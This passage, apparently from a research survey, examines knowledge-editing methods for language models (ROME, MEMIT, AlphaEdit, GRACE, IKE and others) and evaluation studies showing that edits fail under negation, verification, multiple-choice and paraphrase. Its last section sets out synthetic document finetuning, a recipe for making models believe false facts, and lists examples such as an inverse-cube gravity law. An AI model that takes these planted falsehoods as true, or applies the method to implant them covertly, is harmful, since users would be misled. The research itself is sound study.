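In the two-neuron example with $C_0$ as the identity, MEMIT makes only 50% of the intended change at the edited key and 30% at $(0.6, 0.8)$. In practice, a weight on $C_0$ controls the balance between preserving old facts and storing new ones.

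MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, working upward. It first finds the vector that layer 8 should output at the subject's last token. The edit to layer 3 is meant to supply a sixth of the change needed, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on up to layer 8, where the edit is meant to supply all the rest. MEMIT recomputes the keys after editing each layer, because changes in a lower layer affect the inputs to the layers above.

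### Protecting other keys

Developers often need to make edits over months rather than in one batch, so small errors on old facts can build up. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this in *AlphaEdit* by allowing only updates that have no effect on a set of protected keys.

AlphaEdit collects keys $K_0$ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and computes the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^\top$. Eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of zero are directions that none of the protected keys use. If $\hat{U}$ holds these eigenvectors as columns, the matrix $P = \hat{U}\hat{U}^\top$ keeps only the part of a key that lies in the unused directions. Since $PK_0 = 0$, an update of the form $\Delta P$ leaves the output for every protected key unchanged. AlphaEdit then minimizes

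$$\|(W + \Delta P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta P\|^2 + \|\Delta PK_p\|^2$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the update small and the third protects those earlier edits. The solution is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

Suppose $(0.6, 0.8)$ is a protected key in the two-neuron example. The only unused direction is then $(0.8, -0.6)$. The edited key $(1, 0)$ lies partly in that direction, so the update can still change its output while leaving the output for $(0.6, 0.8)$ exactly as it was. This is ideal if the protected key belongs to another subject, but the edit would also have no effect on a paraphrase with the same key.

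Real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat those below 0.01 as zero. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) points out that the guarantee holds only for exact zeros and that the projection also depends on a limited sample of keys. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) confirmed the main editing scores after 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but found serious damage after 5,000 edits and poor results on Phi-3 3.8B and Gemma 2 2B. They suggest that AlphaEdit suits Gemma 2 poorly because the model rescales the MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream, whereas AlphaEdit assumes that the layer adds the new value unchanged.

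ROME and MEMIT now serve mainly as baselines, and newer editors are often compared with AlphaEdit. EvoEdit (2026) extends AlphaEdit by updating the protected directions as edits accumulate. *ManiEdit* (2026) describes MOSE, which multiplies the weights by an orthogonal matrix instead of adding to them, to keep their overall size stable. *KLOD* (2026) compares its method with UltraEdit and LocFT-BF. UltraEdit calculates its update in one step without locating the subject in the prompt. LocFT-BF returns to ordinary further training but chooses carefully which parameters to train.

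*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) introduces GLIME, which also uses further training. GLIME trains the model on the new answer together with some earlier edits and general examples of good and bad responses. It also removes from each update the directions that mattered for earlier edits.

### What an edit cannot depend on

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit all use the key at the subject's last token, which limits what an edit can respond to. Attention heads in a left-to-right model use only the current and earlier positions, so in the prompt "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", no layer's vector at the end of "Darrieux" can depend on "is".

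If the prompt continues with "is not" instead, the key at "Darrieux" is the same, so the edited layer inserts the same value there. This is an inference from how the methods work, not an experimental result. The model could still answer the two prompts differently, because the attention heads and MLPs at "not" can process the inserted value differently. The edited matrix also operates at those later positions, where it may add a further multiple of $r$. But ROME chose the value using only the prompt that ends in "is", so the value was not optimized for "is not".

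The results in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) fit this argument. The researchers edited Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B to change answers such as Darrieux's mother language from French to English. The edited models tended to answer "English" after both "is" and "is not", regardless of which wording the edit had used.

The same reasoning applies to changes of task. "What is the capital city of France?" has the same key at "France" whether the prompt ends there or goes on to list four options. "True or false: The capital city of France is Paris" and "What is NOT the capital city of France?" can have different keys, because the words that change the task come before the subject. After a single ROME edit, a different key can only change how much of $r$ the layer adds at that position; it can't make the layer add a different vector that suits the new task. ROME also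 averages its key over random preceding texts so that the edit will work whatever comes before the subject.

The question can also come after the subject. "Danielle Darrieux's mother language is" and "Danielle Darrieux's birthplace is" have the same key at "Darrieux", so both prompts receive the value about language. The later parts of the network have to use that value for the first prompt but not for the second. Meng and colleagues also note that a fact and its reverse, such as "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", need separate edits because each starts from a different subject.

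This limit wouldn't apply to a model whose attention heads can also attend to later tokens. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, edited two such models, LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, which fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text. In these models, even the blank positions after the prompt can affect the vector at the subject's last token, so Park and Jo had to include the blanks when computing the key.

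### Whether tracing shows where to edit

Averaged over many facts, ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL worked best at the subject's last token in the middle layers, which matched the causal tracing results. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the match holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing finds one fact mainly in layer 5 and another in layer 17, each should be easiest to edit in the layer where tracing found it.

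"Does Localization Inform Editing?" separately edited 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly, testing each at nine different layers. It scored each edit by the rise in the new answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in this score, and adding the tracing result for each fact and layer raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, stronger tracing effects were associated with slightly worse edits (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

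ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't be the only reason tracing explained so little. Hase and colleagues also tested MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning, and tried erasing or strengthening facts as well as replacing them. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more unexplained, but tracing explained at most another 3.2 percentage points. They got similar results with paraphrase and locality scores, and with GPT-2 XL.

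They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what other layers contribute. If so, a successful edit doesn't show that the edited layer held the original fact, which weakens one of the main arguments for ROME's account of storage. The original fact may also remain stored elsewhere in the network and still influence the model's answers to prompts where the edit has little effect.

Tracing does seem to find the right token to edit. In Park and Jo's experiments, tracing pointed to the subject's last token in LLaDA and Dream, and MEMIT edits to both models worked best there. But the best layers for editing only partly overlapped with those identified by tracing, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying them out. They compared averages over many facts, so their results don't contradict those of Hase and colleagues. Researchers often edit a fixed set of layers anyway. For example, Jung and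 colleagues edit layers 4 to 8 in both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Learned editors, side memories and prompts

Other families of editors differ in where they keep the new fact and what makes the model use it.

| Family | Where the new fact is | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Locate-then-edit (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | Changed MLP matrices | A key similar to the edited subject's |
| Learned editors (MEND, RLEdit) | Changed parameters | No separate trigger |
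| Side memories (GRACE, WISE) | An added cache or memory | A match with a stored key, or a router's choice |
| Editing by context (IKE, MO-IKE) | The prompt | The presence of the added text |

MEND uses a second, smaller network to compute the edit. Ordinary training on a new fact produces a gradient, which shows how to adjust each parameter to make the new answer more probable. Applying this adjustment directly may affect many other facts, so the small network is trained in advance, on many example edits, to turn such gradients into better-targeted changes. The changed parameters are used for every prompt, so how far an edit spreads depends on what the small network learned. RLEdit, which *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) describes as an extension of MEND, trains the network with reinforcement learning and takes earlier edits into account.

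GRACE leaves the original parameters unchanged and adds a cache of keys and values to one layer. If the layer's input is close enough to a stored key, the cache supplies the stored value as the layer's output. Otherwise, the model runs as before. A strict threshold protects unrelated prompts but may miss paraphrases. WISE stores edits in a side memory, and a router chooses between that memory and the model's original knowledge for each prompt. If the cache lookup or routing decision is based on the end of the prompt, it can depend on words after the subject, unlike ROME's key.

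Editing by context leaves the model entirely unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt, so it also works on commercial models whose parameters are not public. IKE, an early method of this kind, adds three types of example. Wang and colleagues illustrate them with a new phone:

- COPY states the new fact: "The newest iPhone is → iPhone 17".
- UPDATE gives it after a paraphrase: "The latest iPhone in the generation is → iPhone 17".
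- RETAIN gives a related fact that should stay the same: "The newest iPad is → iPad M5 Pro".

More RETAIN examples help protect other facts but can make the edit fail. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a retriever, MO-IKE, to choose which examples to include and in what order. The added text comes before the question, so it can influence how the model processes every word of the question, including a "not" after the subject. But the edit lasts only while the text is in the prompt. If the retriever fails to match a question to the edited fact and leaves out the new information, the model answers from its old knowledge.

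## Whether an edit holds when the question changes

An editing method may change Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English in a model, pass the usual tests of edit success, generality and locality, and still fail when someone asks about the fact in another way. The table lists prompts for this edit, starting with the edited prompt and continuing with prompts that are less and less like it.

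| Test | Prompt | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt | The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is | English |
| Ordinary question | Answer the question. What is Danielle Darrieux's mother language? | English |
| Negation | The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not | Anything except English |
| Verification | True or false: The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is English. | True |
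| Choice | What is Danielle Darrieux's mother language? A) French B) English | B |
| Consequence | In which country did Danielle Darrieux's mother language originate? | England |

A failure on any of these tests has three likely causes. The edit may not have stored the new fact. It may have stored the fact in a form the model uses for one task but not for others. Or the model may be bad at the task, in which case it would also fail with facts it learned in training. To tell these causes apart, one needs to know how the edited model completes the edited prompt and how the unedited model performs on the same test, but many studies report only the former.

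### Ordinary questions

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether editors can correct mistakes that models actually make. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" (Horacio Coppola). They kept only the questions each model had answered incorrectly, applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model, and asked the question again. Averaged over six editors, Llama 2 7B Chat then answered 38.5% of the questions correctly, compared with the figure of about 96% that editing papers usually report.

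Little of this difference comes from harder questions. Yang and colleagues' edits to Llama 2 7B Chat, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B averaged 95.6% on QAEdit when they scored them in the usual way, and 38.9% when they asked ordinary questions. The same change of test lowered the average from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact and from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE, an older set of questions for testing editors.

The usual test differs from ordinary question answering in four ways. It gives the model the edited prompt without any instructions. It uses teacher forcing, so the model predicts each token of the answer after seeing the correct earlier ones. It cuts the output off at the length of the right answer, and it gives partial credit for each matching token. Yang and colleagues instead put instructions before the question, let the model continue from its own output until it stopped naturally, and had GPT-4o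 mini judge the whole answer.

They compared these choices on 3,000 QAEdit questions with Llama 3 8B. The table combines their separate comparisons, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and the figures are percentages.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 90.8 | 99.8 |
| Instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
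| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 59.2 | 3.6 |
| Judging the whole answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 48.2 | 0.3 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 10.8 | 0.0 |

Teacher forcing raises scores because it replaces each wrong token with the correct one before the model predicts the next. For example, if "Horacio Coppola" is two tokens and the edited model would start its answer with "Walter", it gets the first token wrong. The test then supplies "Horacio", which makes "Coppola" easy to predict, so the model scores 50% even though it would not have written "Horacio Coppola" on its own.

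Teacher forcing also raises the scores of unedited models. Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025), in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, found that unedited GPT-J scored 27.8% on ZsRE with teacher forcing and 6.6% when it wrote its own answers. They also found that the scoring method can change which editor looks best. On CounterFact with GPT-J, MEMIT came first of four editors when the test only compared the probabilities of the old and new answers, but third when the model had to write the new answer, behind two methods that simply put the new fact in the prompt.

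Yang and colleagues blame teacher forcing and the cut-off for most of the inflation. For the four editors that still worked at all with instructions, the cut-off mattered more. It accounts for 23 of the 43 points that ROME lost, compared with 8 for teacher forcing. (The sizes depend on the order of the steps. Without instructions, removing teacher forcing cost ROME only 2 points and removing the cut-off cost it 48.)

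The cut-off hides whatever the model writes after the right answer. One edited model answered a question about the first Nobel Prize in physics with "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and then kept repeating the name. Another gave "Mary Kom", the intended answer to a question about the Indian parliament, and continued into a sentence about boxing. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adopted a grading template from Yang and colleagues that marks a repeated answer as incorrect. Such an answer would annoy a user, but it isn't evidence that the model lacks the fact.

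ROME's results in Llama 3 8B therefore point to several problems. Without instructions or teacher forcing, the model wrote the new answer 95% of the time if the output was cut to the right length, so ROME had rarely failed to store the edit. Adding instructions reduced this to 78%, which means that the edit depended somewhat on the surrounding text. The remaining loss came from the model continuing to write after the answer. Models trained only on raw text often do this, so Llama 3 8B may have had some of this weakness before the edit. That can't fully explain the problem, because ROME scored only 58.5% in Llama 2 7B Chat, a model tuned to answer questions.

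The other editors failed in different ways. On the full set of questions, GRACE scored between 1% and 2% in all three models. Yang and colleagues attribute the poor results of GRACE and WISE mainly to errors that follow a correct answer. That explanation fits WISE, whose score fell from 48% to 11% when the model could decide when to stop, but not GRACE, whose score had already fallen to 0.3% before that change. The instructions probably stopped the input from matching a key in GRACE's cache, so the model never received the new fact stored there.

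Paraphrasing the question lowered the scores further. In Llama 2 7B Chat, ROME fell from 58.5% to 41.1% and MEMIT from 55.2% to 45.0%, while FT-M fell only from 61.1% to 56.0%.

### A thousand edits in a row

All of these results come from models with a single edit. Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another, using questions that all three unedited models had got wrong, and tested the edited facts at the end. The success rate on ordinary questions averaged about 9%, but FT-M scored 40.5% and the other editors averaged only about 3%. MEND scored zero, and ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less in every model.

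Many of FT-M's edits held, but the method badly damaged other knowledge. Its locality on ordinary questions was 7% in Llama 2 7B Chat, 20% in Mistral 7B and 0.4% in Llama 3 8B. GRACE had perfect locality but almost no success, as expected, because its cache is hardly ever triggered.

Later edits can destroy facts that an editor stored successfully. Yang and colleagues used MEMIT to write 100 facts into Llama 3 8B in five batches of 20, and retested the earlier batches after each new one. The first batch did well at the start but declined quickly, and each new batch was less successful than the one before. MEMIT did better when it wrote all the facts in a single batch. With 1,000 edits, however, neither MEMIT nor FT-M reached 30% on Llama 3 8B at any batch size tested. These experiments did not include AlphaEdit, an editor designed to withstand long sequences of edits.

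### Negation

Liu and colleagues tested AlphaEdit and eight related editors. They made 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, to the chat-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and counted an edit as successful only if the output matched the new answer exactly. The table gives their results for AlphaEdit, in percent. WikiCounterFact is another set of false facts for testing editors.

| Facts and model | New answer after "is" | New answer after "is not" | New statement judged true |
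|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, Llama 3 8B | 95.6 | 73.1 | 76.5 |
| CounterFact, Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.0 | 63.4 | 31.2 |
| ZsRE, Llama 3 8B | 94.2 | 87.5 | 70.9 |
| ZsRE, Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4 | 71.8 | 47.3 |
| WikiCounterFact, Llama 3 8B | 65.4 | 4.2 | 65.8 |
| WikiCounterFact, Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.0 | 9.2 | 16.8 |

On CounterFact and ZsRE, the models usually gave the new answer even when "not" made it wrong. Editing with the negated sentence made little difference. After AlphaEdit edited Llama 3 8B to complete "is not" with the new answer on CounterFact, the model also gave that answer after "is" 83% of the time. One would expect this from an editor that makes its change at the subject's name, before the model has processed the "not".

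WikiCounterFact is a clear exception. Across all nine editors and both models, the new answer followed "is not" only 2% to 15% of the time. With MEMIT, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer after "is" 77.5% of the time and after "is not" 6.2% of the time. Long answers are harder to match exactly, but that would lower both figures. Liu and colleagues conclude that all nine editors collapse on all four datasets, which is too strong a conclusion for WikiCounterFact. Their experiments don't show why its results are so different.

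They also report a more lenient measure, which only requires the new answer to be more probable than the old one. On WikiCounterFact, this was the case after "is not" in 62% to 87% of cases. Such high scores could mean that the edit wrongly spread to the negated prompt or that it had no effect there, because an unedited model that handles negation correctly should produce the same result. If it has stored the fact that Darrieux's mother language is French, it should give "is not English" a higher probability than "is not French".

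Liu and colleagues don't give the unedited models' scores on negated prompts, which would help show whether editing caused the errors. If an unedited model often completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the model handles negation poorly, and this would affect any fact, edited or not. If it rarely does, editing caused the errors. Either way, a failure to store the fact can't explain them, because the models wrote the new answer too often rather than too rarely.

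### Judging the edited statement

The last column of the table comes from a true-or-false test. Liu and colleagues turned each edit into a statement, such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English", and instructed the model to act as a strict fact-checker. After editing with AlphaEdit, Qwen 2.5 7B completed 86.0% of the CounterFact prompts with the new answer but judged only 31.2% of the corresponding statements true. The other eight editors scored 27% to 37% on the same test.

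Liu and colleagues don't report an unedited score here either, but their scoring method implies that it would be zero. They dropped every statement that the model judged true both before and after the edit, so a model whose verdicts hadn't changed would have only rejected statements left. The 31.2% therefore reflects verdicts that changed.

The same rule makes the editors look worse than they are. Suppose a model accepts 20 of 100 statements both before and after the edits, and the edits cause it to accept 25 of the other 80. It now accepts 45 of the 100 statements, but its score is 25 out of 80, or 31%.

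Since every statement in the test contains the new answer, a model can also do well by judging every statement true. Qwen 2.5 7B may have done this after edits with an editor called EMMET. It wrote the new answer to only 38% of the prompts from MQuAKE, another editing benchmark, but judged 74% of the statements true. Other editors scored 12% to 17% on the same test. Pairing each statement with one that contains the old answer would show whether the model had accepted the new fact or had just become more likely to judge any statement true.

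Qwen wrote most of the new CounterFact answers, so its low score is unlikely to come from a failure to store them. It could also give verdicts, since Liu and colleagues kept only statements that it had labelled true or false before the edit. The instruction to be strict may have made it less likely to answer "True", and a test on real facts that it can state correctly would measure this effect. Unless the effect is very large, the most likely explanation is that AlphaEdit changed what Qwen writes much more than what it labels true.

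Not every edited model behaves this way. Llama 3 8B accepted 76.5% of the CounterFact statements after the same edits, and on WikiCounterFact it accepted new answers about as often as it wrote them. The content of an edit also seems to matter. Qwen accepted more statements from ZsRE, where the new answers are generally true, than from CounterFact, where they are false. A false answer may conflict with other facts about the subject that the model learned in training.

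### Choosing between the old answer and the new

A multiple-choice question can list both the old answer and the new one. Gu and colleagues used such questions to test 1,000 ZsRE facts that they wrote into Llama 3 8B Instruct with AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. For example, the unedited model named Aubert as the discoverer of the asteroid 14 Irene, and the edit changed this to the correct answer, John Russell Hind. The researchers call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer without teacher forcing but does not choose it from the list.

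They also repeated the questions with short passages added to the prompt. Some passages supported the old answer, some the new one, and some a third answer that was not among the options. The table shows how often the model wrote the new answer and how often it chose it from the options, in percent.

| Model | Wrote it | Chose it, no passage | Passage for the old answer | Passage for the new answer | Passage for a third answer |
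|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 18.1 | 33.7 | 14.0 | 88.5 | 31.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0 | 79.4 | 5.9 | 93.5 | 53.6 |
| RLEdit | 72.5 | 41.9 | 15.9 | 89.1 | 36.6 |
| UltraEdit | 58.5 | 37.3 | 14.5 | 88.9 | 30.1 |

AlphaEdit produced no overall gap between writing the new answer and choosing it. After edits with RLEdit, the model must have written the new answer but failed to choose it for at least 31% of the facts, and after edits with UltraEdit, for at least 21%. Surface compliance is therefore a serious problem for RLEdit and UltraEdit, but not a property of knowledge editing in general.

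It's not clear that RLEdit and UltraEdit made the model choose the new answer more often. In this set of results, the models edited with them chose it only 8 and 4 points more often, respectively, than the unedited model, and elsewhere Gu and colleagues describe both as falling below the unedited model. The unedited model's score also ranged from about 38% to 51% with other versions of the prompt.

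RLEdit had clearly stored something, since the new answer was on average about 3,500 times as probable as the old one when the edited model wrote freely. The model could also choose the new answer, as it did nearly 80% of the time after AlphaEdit. The remaining explanation is that RLEdit stored the fact in a form that helps with writing but not with choosing. The location of the edits may also matter. AlphaEdit changed layers 4 to 8 of Llama's 32, while the other two editors changed layers between 11 and 24. An earlier change has more chance to affect what the later layers do for each task, but the three editors differ in too many other ways to show that this is the reason.

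This result could come from separate storage for each task, but the old fact may also still be in the network, and the multiple-choice question could bring it back by listing the old answer. A model might write "John Russell Hind" when the prompt doesn't mention Aubert, but choose "Aubert" when that name is listed. Davidson and colleagues saw something similar when models trained on replacement facts wrote only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new. Replacing "Aubert" in the list with another wrong name would help separate these explanations. If the edited model then chose the new answer, competition from the old fact would be the better explanation.

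The added passages had a stronger effect than the edits. A passage supporting the old answer reduced AlphaEdit's score from 79.4% to 5.9%, below the unedited model's 14.0%. Gu and colleagues take such shifts as a sign that edited knowledge is fragile. But the prompt told the model to use the given information as well as its own knowledge, so a model that follows a relevant passage is doing what it was asked. The unedited model also followed the passages. It chose the new answer 88.5% of the time when a passage supported it, a higher score than any of the three editors achieved without a passage.

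A passage on an unrelated subject roughly halved how often the unedited model chose the new answer, from 33.7% to 17.6%. Such a large change from irrelevant text suggests that the model's choices depend on much more than its factual knowledge.

Gu and colleagues then edited the same facts twice more, first to a false answer and then back to the true one. The model edited with AlphaEdit chose the true answer 79.4% of the time after the first round but only 56.8% after the third, which had the same target. The rate fell from 41.9% to 27.8% with RLEdit and from 37.3% to 34.2% with UltraEdit. The researchers conclude that conflicting edits leave residues that make a fact harder to restore. However, the model had received 1,000 edits after the first round and 3,000 after the third, and the researchers also found that AlphaEdit damages general abilities more as edits accumulate. The decline might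 have been similar if the 2,000 extra edits had concerned other facts.

### What follows from the edited fact

Changing one fact often requires changes to others. Cohen, Biran and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, published a benchmark called RippleEdits in 2024 to test this. It has about 5,000 edits and six kinds of test. Take an invented edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother, Nicholas Carminowe:

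- Nicholas Carminowe should now have Prince as a sibling.
- A question about the professions of Prince's siblings should now include Carminowe's.
- A question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should now include Carminowe.
- Prince Roger Nelson, which is Prince's full name, should have the same new brother.
- Tyka Nelson should still be Prince's sister.
- Prince's mother should stay the same.

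Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models. The methods were good at changing the chosen fact but did poorly on most of the six tests. Results were better on larger models, and stating the new fact in the prompt gave the best results.

MQuAKE (2023) focuses on questions that need several steps. In an example from Pohl and colleagues, an edit changes the British prime minister from Rishi Sunak to Keir Starmer, so the answer to a question about the prime minister's spouse should change too. In their tests of GPT-J, which had to answer immediately, MEMIT raised the MQuAKE score from 5.0% to 15.3%, and the better of two methods that put the new facts in the prompt reached 21.3%.

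The scores on these benchmarks can be misleading. Pohl and colleagues used the standard method for both, which counts an answer as right if the expected words appear anywhere in the model's text. On RippleEdits, unedited GPT-J scored 54.3%, slightly more than it did after any of the four editing methods. An unedited model does well on tests of facts that should stay the same, and some of the matches are accidental. When asked where Alcide De Gasperi worked, one model wrote about the Italian parliament and then added that he was born in Rome. The method counted this as correct because the expected answer was "Rome".

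*UniEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger benchmark, with 311,000 edits from 25 fields of knowledge. Its generality tests go beyond paraphrases to reversed relations, alternative names, chains of several facts and combinations of these. The table gives the paper's results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent. SERAC uses a separately trained model to answer questions that seem to concern an edit, and IKE puts the new fact and some examples in the prompt.

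| Editor | Edit success | Generality | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.7 | 51.8 | 100.0 |
| ROME | 75.8 | 51.4 | 95.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1 | 55.1 | 98.7 |
| GRACE | 99.9 | 51.9 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 69.0 | 93.5 |
| SERAC | 99.0 | 83.7 | 84.3 |
| IKE | 93.5 | 89.5 | 80.8 |

ROME's generality score of 51.4% is slightly below the unedited model's score in the first row. In GPT-J, ROME raised generality from 33.0% to 45.3%, but SERAC and IKE reached about 80%.

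After most ROME and AlphaEdit edits, the model could answer the edited prompt, so failure to store the new fact explains only part of these methods' poor generality. IKE's score shows that Llama 3.1 8B can usually work out the consequences of a new fact when it is in the prompt, but not that the model can do so from memory. To name the spouse of a new prime minister from memory, a model has to recall the edited fact and use it to recall another, without writing out the intermediate step. It might find this difficult even with two facts from its original training. Reversed relations are hard for a similar reason, since models often can't reverse facts they learned in ordinary training. The fairest comparison would therefore be with the model's performance on similar questions about unedited facts it knows. SERAC also had the advantage of training on other examples from UniEdit, and its generality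 fell considerably when those examples covered only one field.

### From a statement to a question

An engineer will probably have a new fact as a statement, while users will ask about it in questions. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) tested the step from statement to question in LLaDA 8B and Dream 7B, the two diffusion models that Park and Jo edited. These models can also use words that come after the subject. The results are from October 2026.

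Guo and colleagues found that the first attention layer in LLaDA brings the wording of the relation to the subject's position, and the early MLP layers then look up the fact. The lookup key for an edit to Darrieux's mother language can therefore differ from the key for a question about her birthplace. The drawback is that two wordings of the same relation can also have different keys, so an edit fitted to one wording may have little effect on another.

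Their editor, Multi-View Edit, is designed to cover this variation. It hides the answer in a single statement and makes many versions by also hiding some of the relation's words or by adding text before or after. It then searches for one value that produces the new answer in every version, and writes that value into the MLP layer using the average of the versions' keys. The comparison method, Single-View, also adds text but never hides the relation's words.

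Guo and colleagues tested both on 2,272 QAEdit questions that the models had got completely wrong before editing. The models wrote their own answers, which the researchers classed as right, partly right or wrong. The figures are percentages.

| Model and editor | Original question: right | Right or partly right | Paraphrase: right | Right or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B, Single-View | 14.9 | 26.2 | 11.7 | 23.3 |
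| LLaDA 8B, Multi-View | 17.6 | 32.5 | 12.6 | 25.5 |
| LLaDA 8B, Multi-View with partly revealed answers | 35.0 | 51.1 | 26.7 | 43.7 |
| Dream 7B, Single-View | 20.1 | 38.1 | 16.5 | 33.1 |
| Dream 7B, Multi-View | 23.8 | 44.6 | 20.2 | 39.3 |

Covering more wordings helped only a little. The method in the third row, which uses an idea from Park and Jo, doubled the share of right answers in LLaDA. A diffusion model fills in a long answer over several steps, so after the first step the answer is partly visible. An edit fitted only to completely hidden answers may produce the first token and then fail on the rest. Fitting the edit to partly visible answers as well fixes much of this. So a large part of the apparent failure to get from statements to questions came from not finishing the answer.

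Even the best of these editors left most answers to paraphrased questions wrong or only partly right. Multi-View Edit scored 99.2% on CounterFact paraphrases in Dream, but that test used different facts and only required the new answer to be more probable than the old one. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't show how much accuracy drops when a statement becomes a question. Measuring that drop would require letting the models freely complete the original QAEdit statements. If they failed there too, the editor had not stored a usable answer.

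### One edit for each way of asking

Guo and colleagues also edited facts in both directions and tested them on BAKE, a benchmark that includes questions that give the new answer and ask for the subject. LLaDA and Dream can use text in either direction, but an edit from subject to answer alone barely changed their scores on these reverse questions. LLaDA went from 22.4% to 22.5%, and Dream from 20.3% to 20.1%. When Multi-View Edit also wrote a separate association from the new answer to the subject, the scores rose to 63.2% for LLaDA and 83.6% for Dream.

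BAKE also has a true-or-false version of the reverse test, which shows why the score before editing matters. BAKE assumes this score is zero for every model, but Guo and colleagues found that LLaDA already gave the desired "yes" 30.6% of the time and Dream 18.2%. Forward edits with the single-view method raised these figures to 38.9% and 32.1%, even though the models did no better on reverse questions. The edits may have made the right statement easier to recognize or made the models more likely to answer "yes" in general. A set of false statements would be needed to tell which.

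Of these studies, this two-way editing comes closest to editing each task separately. It still falls short, because Guo and colleagues wrote both associations into the same layers, and reversing the direction of a fact is not the same as changing the task. None of the studies edited the components that matter for a fact on one task, such as those Elhelo and colleagues found by ablation, separately from the components for another task.

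Such an experiment could test whether a fact is stored for one task only. An engineer would edit the components for open questions to make Lyon the capital of France, then test the model on open questions, multiple choice and verification. The engineer would then repeat this with the components for each of the other tasks. If every edit changed the answers only on its own task, a correction that holds across tasks would need one edit per task. If an edit to one set of components changed the answers on all the tasks, shared storage would be more likely, and failures like Qwen's on true-or-false statements would need another explanation.

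## Changing or removing a fact by further training

A direct edit such as ROME's uses one prompt to find a new value and writes it into one layer. An engineer can instead train the model further on new texts about the fact. If the texts are varied enough, some will state the fact outright, while others will assume it, use it in a calculation, or mention the answer before the subject. To predict them all well, the model has to change whatever it uses in each context. Training on varied texts should help whether the model stores the fact separately for each task or keeps one shared record that it fails to retrieve on some prompts.

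Varying the wording of the training sentences is not enough by itself. Berglund and colleagues trained models on 30 versions of each sentence, all in the same order, and the models still couldn't reverse the facts. Davidson and colleagues' models kept accepting old answers that the new sentences did not rule out.

### Synthetic document finetuning

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used synthetic document finetuning (SDF) to make models treat false statements as true. One of these was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. The method has four steps:

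1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the statement is true, with supporting background and likely consequences.
2. Have a language model list types of document that could exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then think of specific documents of each type, write them and revise them.
3. Put a short tag at the start of each document, and add an equal number of ordinary web pages.
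4. Train a chat-tuned model to predict the text of the documents and web pages, but not the tag.

The tag and the web pages are meant to keep the model from bringing up cake temperatures in unrelated conversations. The main experiments used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact, or about 20 million tokens. The training adjusted small added matrices of rank 64 rather than the model's original parameters. Rank-one matrices also worked well after ten passes through the documents. ROME's update also has rank one but changes only one layer, so SDF's broader effect doesn't seem to require a complicated change to each matrix.

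Variety in the documents matters. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied how many prompts they used to generate them. At the low end, every document paraphrased the original description. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as models trained on varied documents, but did much worse when they had to use the fact indirectly.

### Twenty-four false facts

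In their main experiments, Slocum and colleagues put one false fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B. They sorted the facts by plausibility.

| Category | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before the model's knowledge cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections in 2022 |
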